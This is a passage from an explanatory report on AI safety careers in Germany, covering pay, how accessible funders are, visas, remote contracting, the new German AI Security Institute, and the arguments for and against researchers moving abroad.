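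The highest salaries also depend more on the employer than on the city. Anthropic offers its engineers in Munich more than twice the BIBB salary, although not for safety research. The jobs at Survival and Flourishing Corp are remote, so someone in Leipzig could earn the salary without paying Bay Area rent, if the company can employ people in Germany.

Low pay may keep more people out of AI safety than it drives abroad. An experienced engineer in German industry would probably have to take a pay cut to become a policy researcher at interface. Public pay scales can't rise as quickly as the market. Pralle and colleagues cite a report by the payroll company Rise that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023.

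### Is money scarce, or only hard to reach from Germany?

Cankaya's view that funding is the whole problem seems odd given the funding totals. Manifund's estimates for 13 funders add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund warns that many figures are best guesses and that some money appears twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026, by far the largest figure, is for catastrophic risks in general. But even half of the 2026 total would be well above the 2025 total.

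Most of this money is hard to apply for. Only six of the 13 funders accept general applications, and Manifund expects those six to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of the total. Coefficient Giving has open calls for certain kinds of work but usually finds its grantees through its own research. The remaining six, including the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, account for about $710 million and currently have no open application. Their staff decide whom to approach and are more likely to have heard of a project in Berkeley or London than one in Aachen.

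Funders with an interest in Europe can be just as hard to reach. The Astralis Foundation wants to build up AI safety and governance in Europe and expects to move about $100 million this year, but it doesn't accept unsolicited requests. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives. Other programmes exclude Germany. Mercor's $5 million safety fund is open only to applicants in the United States and the UK, and NVIDIA has promised $250 million of computing power to British researchers.

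But small projects have trouble getting money in every country. The new initiative grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a share of $1 million and funded 33 of them, about 6 per cent, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many grants of $10,000 to $150,000, gave about $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. People who live on grants of this size can work from anywhere, including Germany, so this drop in funding probably hurt them more than it hurt large organisations in London.

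German projects also have funding options they may not be using. Coefficient Giving has an open call for training programmes, events, groups and coworking spaces, and promises a decision within three months. The call closely matches what AI Safety Berlin does, but the network's organisers said in 2025 that they weren't actively looking for money. BlueDot offers career grants of about $20,000 to $200,000 and decides in 12 days on average.

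Berlin now also has a large donor, GTR Foundation's AI Safety Fund. It asks for a proposal of one to three pages and a CV, and aims to reply within 21 days. Manifund expects the fund to give about $10 million this year, which is about half a per cent of the worldwide total. That money could change a great deal in Germany if most of it stayed there, but the fund has no geographic focus, and its grantees include Apollo Research in London.

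Money for AI safety seems plentiful for people funders already know and scarce for everyone else. People in Germany are probably in the second group more often because they live far from most funders, not because funders dislike German projects. Coefficient Giving's public lists contain 232 grants for 2025, so anyone could count how many went to Germany. A low count might only mean that few Germans applied, so success rates by country would be a better measure, but funders would have to publish them.

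### Caution, language and visas

Robert Kralisch's claim that German culture discourages career risks does not explain emigration well. A cautious engineer would stay in a permanent job close to home, which fits Vazquez Nuñez's account of people who drift into other work. Caution might also make emigration look more common than it is, because if only the least cautious people enter AI safety, the field will be full of people who are also willing to move abroad.

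Kralisch offered only an impression, and short contracts could explain the same behaviour without reference to national character. A Spanish or Canadian engineer might also hesitate to give up a permanent job for a nine-week fellowship. Longer contracts would help, as would ways to try the work without resigning. German law already lets employees of companies with more than 45 staff, in most cases, reduce their hours for one to five years and then return to full-time work, which is long enough for several part-time research projects.

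Language matters more in policy than in research. Jessica Pu Wang of SAIGE notes that technical research often happens in English, so a German researcher can easily work in London and a foreign one can work in Tübingen. Policy work in Berlin often requires fluent German. That gives German speakers a good reason to stay, since they would lose this advantage in Washington, but it keeps the foreign researchers who come to Berlin's meetups out of many jobs in and around the government.

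For German citizens, visa rules are mostly a reason to stay. They can take a job in Paris or Brussels without a permit, but they need one for the United States and, since Brexit, for the UK. Students from outside the EU will need a permit in Germany too, and a six-month grant from an American foundation may not be enough to get one. A graduate from India or Brazil therefore has less reason than a German classmate to turn down a British or American job that comes with visa sponsorship.

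### Working from Germany for someone abroad

A remote job lets people stay without waiting for a German employer. But most foreign AI safety organisations are small and have no legal entity in Germany, so they often hire people as contractors. A contractor sends invoices, arranges their own health insurance and pension, and gets no paid holiday. If they work for only one client and follow its instructions like a member of staff, the German authorities may decide that they are really an employee and demand the missing social contributions from the client. A cautious organisation may therefore prefer an applicant in London.

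An employer of record avoids this problem. It employs the person under German law, pays their tax and social contributions, and charges a fee, while the foreign organisation directs the work. EA Germany offers a similar service to people on grants. In 2024 it reported hiring 12 grantees of international funders, including Max Räuker, who had a field-building project in AI governance. The grantees worked on various causes, so fewer than 12 worked in AI safety. Tegeler and Gruban quote the founder of a global health charity who praised the service's speed and liked that the fee stayed within the EA movement. These figures are two years old, and the terms may have changed.

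Grantees should ask for enough to cover the extra costs. German employers pay social contributions of roughly a fifth on top of the gross salary, so a grant of €60,000 would give a salary of about €50,000 before the service takes its fee. Foresight normally pays its grants in a lump sum and leaves tax to the recipient. A freelancer who receives 18 months' income at once may pay a higher tax rate than if the payments were spread over two years.

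Time zones make it easy to work remotely from Berlin for a London organisation, but hard to do so for a Californian one. Berlin is one hour ahead of London, so colleagues who both work from nine to five share seven hours. San Francisco is nine hours behind Berlin, so someone in Berlin who works from eleven to seven shares only the last hour with colleagues who start at nine. This is enough for a short meeting, but questions that come up afterwards have to wait until the next day. Even that hour, from six to seven in the evening, may be difficult for parents of small children.

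Some organisations manage well with distributed teams. The Astralis Foundation's staff work remotely from the UK, the US and Sweden, and Survival and Flourishing Corp brings people together for two to four weeks a year. Experienced people can probably work this way without losing much. Beginners lose more, because they need to ask many small questions and they learn from overhearing how others choose or abandon projects. They also miss conversations in which someone mentions that a team is about to hire.

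A desk at a Berlin coworking space makes remote work less lonely, but the people nearby usually work on something else, and an employee of an AI company can't discuss an unreleased model with them. Local grants can help people without an employer, but Foresight's call for proposals closed on 31 October, and it has not announced another.

### The German AI Security Institute

The German government's new institute could offer a large group of colleagues with secure jobs in one place, which the other arrangements lack. In June 2026 digital minister Karsten Wildberger promised to staff it with world-class experts who would quickly test new models such as Claude Mythos, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*.

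AISI Deutschland started work in Berlin on 31 August. So far it is a "virtual" institute that draws on staff from two existing authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. At the end of October the government had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or money, according to the Bundestag news report *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). For now, people who want to work there should probably watch for vacancies at the two authorities.

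The institute would be important if it came close to the size its supporters want. They have proposed annual budgets of €60 million to €75 million, similar to the £66 million that the UK institute receives. If a third of €60 million went on staff who cost €120,000 each, the institute could employ about 165 people, many times the number of AI safety jobs that German employers now advertise. This is only an illustration, since the government hasn't accepted any of the proposals.

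Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The *Besserstellungsverbot* rule prevents bodies that receive federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, so the institute might have to offer a salary close to BIBB's. Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up the institute as a state-owned company, like the innovation agency SPRIND. A special law allows SPRIND to pay higher salaries when it has compelling reasons. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association, calls for a similar exemption. Setting up a state-owned company would not be enough, because parliament would also have to pass the exemption.

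Even a modest exemption could help, because the institute doesn't have to match Anthropic's salaries to attract a German researcher in London who would like to live near family. But it does need interesting work, which depends on whether AI companies give it access to unreleased models. Pralle and colleagues think companies may be reluctant, because the Network Agency also enforces the EU's AI Act and could use what it learns against them. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 job advert *Research Director* calls the institute the "world's largest and best-funded team" of its kind and promises direct lines to the prime minister's office.

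It is also unclear how much of the German institute's work would count as AI safety, so alignment researchers can't yet tell whether it will have jobs for them. The BSI is responsible for protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, while the Network Agency handles unintended errors. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* illustrates such errors with a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour. Outside proposals would also cover biological and chemical weapons and the loss of control over AI.

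The location could change too. Berlin is the institute's seat for the first phase only. Saarland offered to cover the rent temporarily and still hopes to host the second phase. A move to Saarbrücken would give students there a major employer but take one away from Berlin, where the policy jobs are. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute's staff will have to advise ministries at short notice.

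### Is it a loss when people leave?

The case for leaving is that the risks from advanced AI cross national borders. If a researcher finds a way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model, people in Germany benefit wherever the researcher lives. Someone who can do better work in London, with more colleagues and access to better models, should therefore probably go. Organisers in Berlin may be sorry to lose them, but field-building aims to reduce the risks, and a larger community in Berlin is useful only if it helps do that.

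What the person would have done otherwise also matters. If Vazquez Nuñez is right, many people are choosing between AI safety abroad and an ordinary job at home. When one of them goes to London, the field gains a researcher and Germany's AI safety community doesn't lose one, because that person wouldn't have worked in it anyway.

The case against leaving is that each departure makes the next one more likely. A researcher who stays in Bonn can supervise theses, speak at the local reading group and perhaps start an organisation that hires others. If they leave, the next student has one fewer reason to stay. The researcher can do the same things in London, so the world loses less than Germany does. But one more mentor could easily make a bigger difference in Bonn, where a student may have nobody to ask, than in London, where students already have other people to ask.

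The argument is strongest for policy. A German ministry needs advisers who speak German, understand how the government works and can meet officials in person, sometimes to discuss classified material. Pralle and colleagues warn that until Germany builds its own capacity, it will depend on what institutes abroad are willing to share. An expert on German AI policy who moves to Washington will be hard to replace, while a technical researcher can often publish the same paper from either country.

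People who leave can come back, and a few years abroad may make them more useful. Someone who has tested models at the UK's AI Security Institute would know how to set up the same work in Berlin. But they are likely to want a senior job, so most of the university posts for beginners wouldn't suit them. Field-builders could keep a list of Germans working abroad and write to them when a post like the one in Bochum appears. The list would cost almost nothing and would begin to show how many people have left.

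Researchers who stay abroad can still mentor students in Germany by video. A researcher in London can spend an hour a week with a student in Saarbrücken without giving up much of their own work, and the student gets advice that may not be available locally. But a mentor in London can't offer the student a job in Saarbrücken, and after a few months of mentoring the student may well decide to move to London too.
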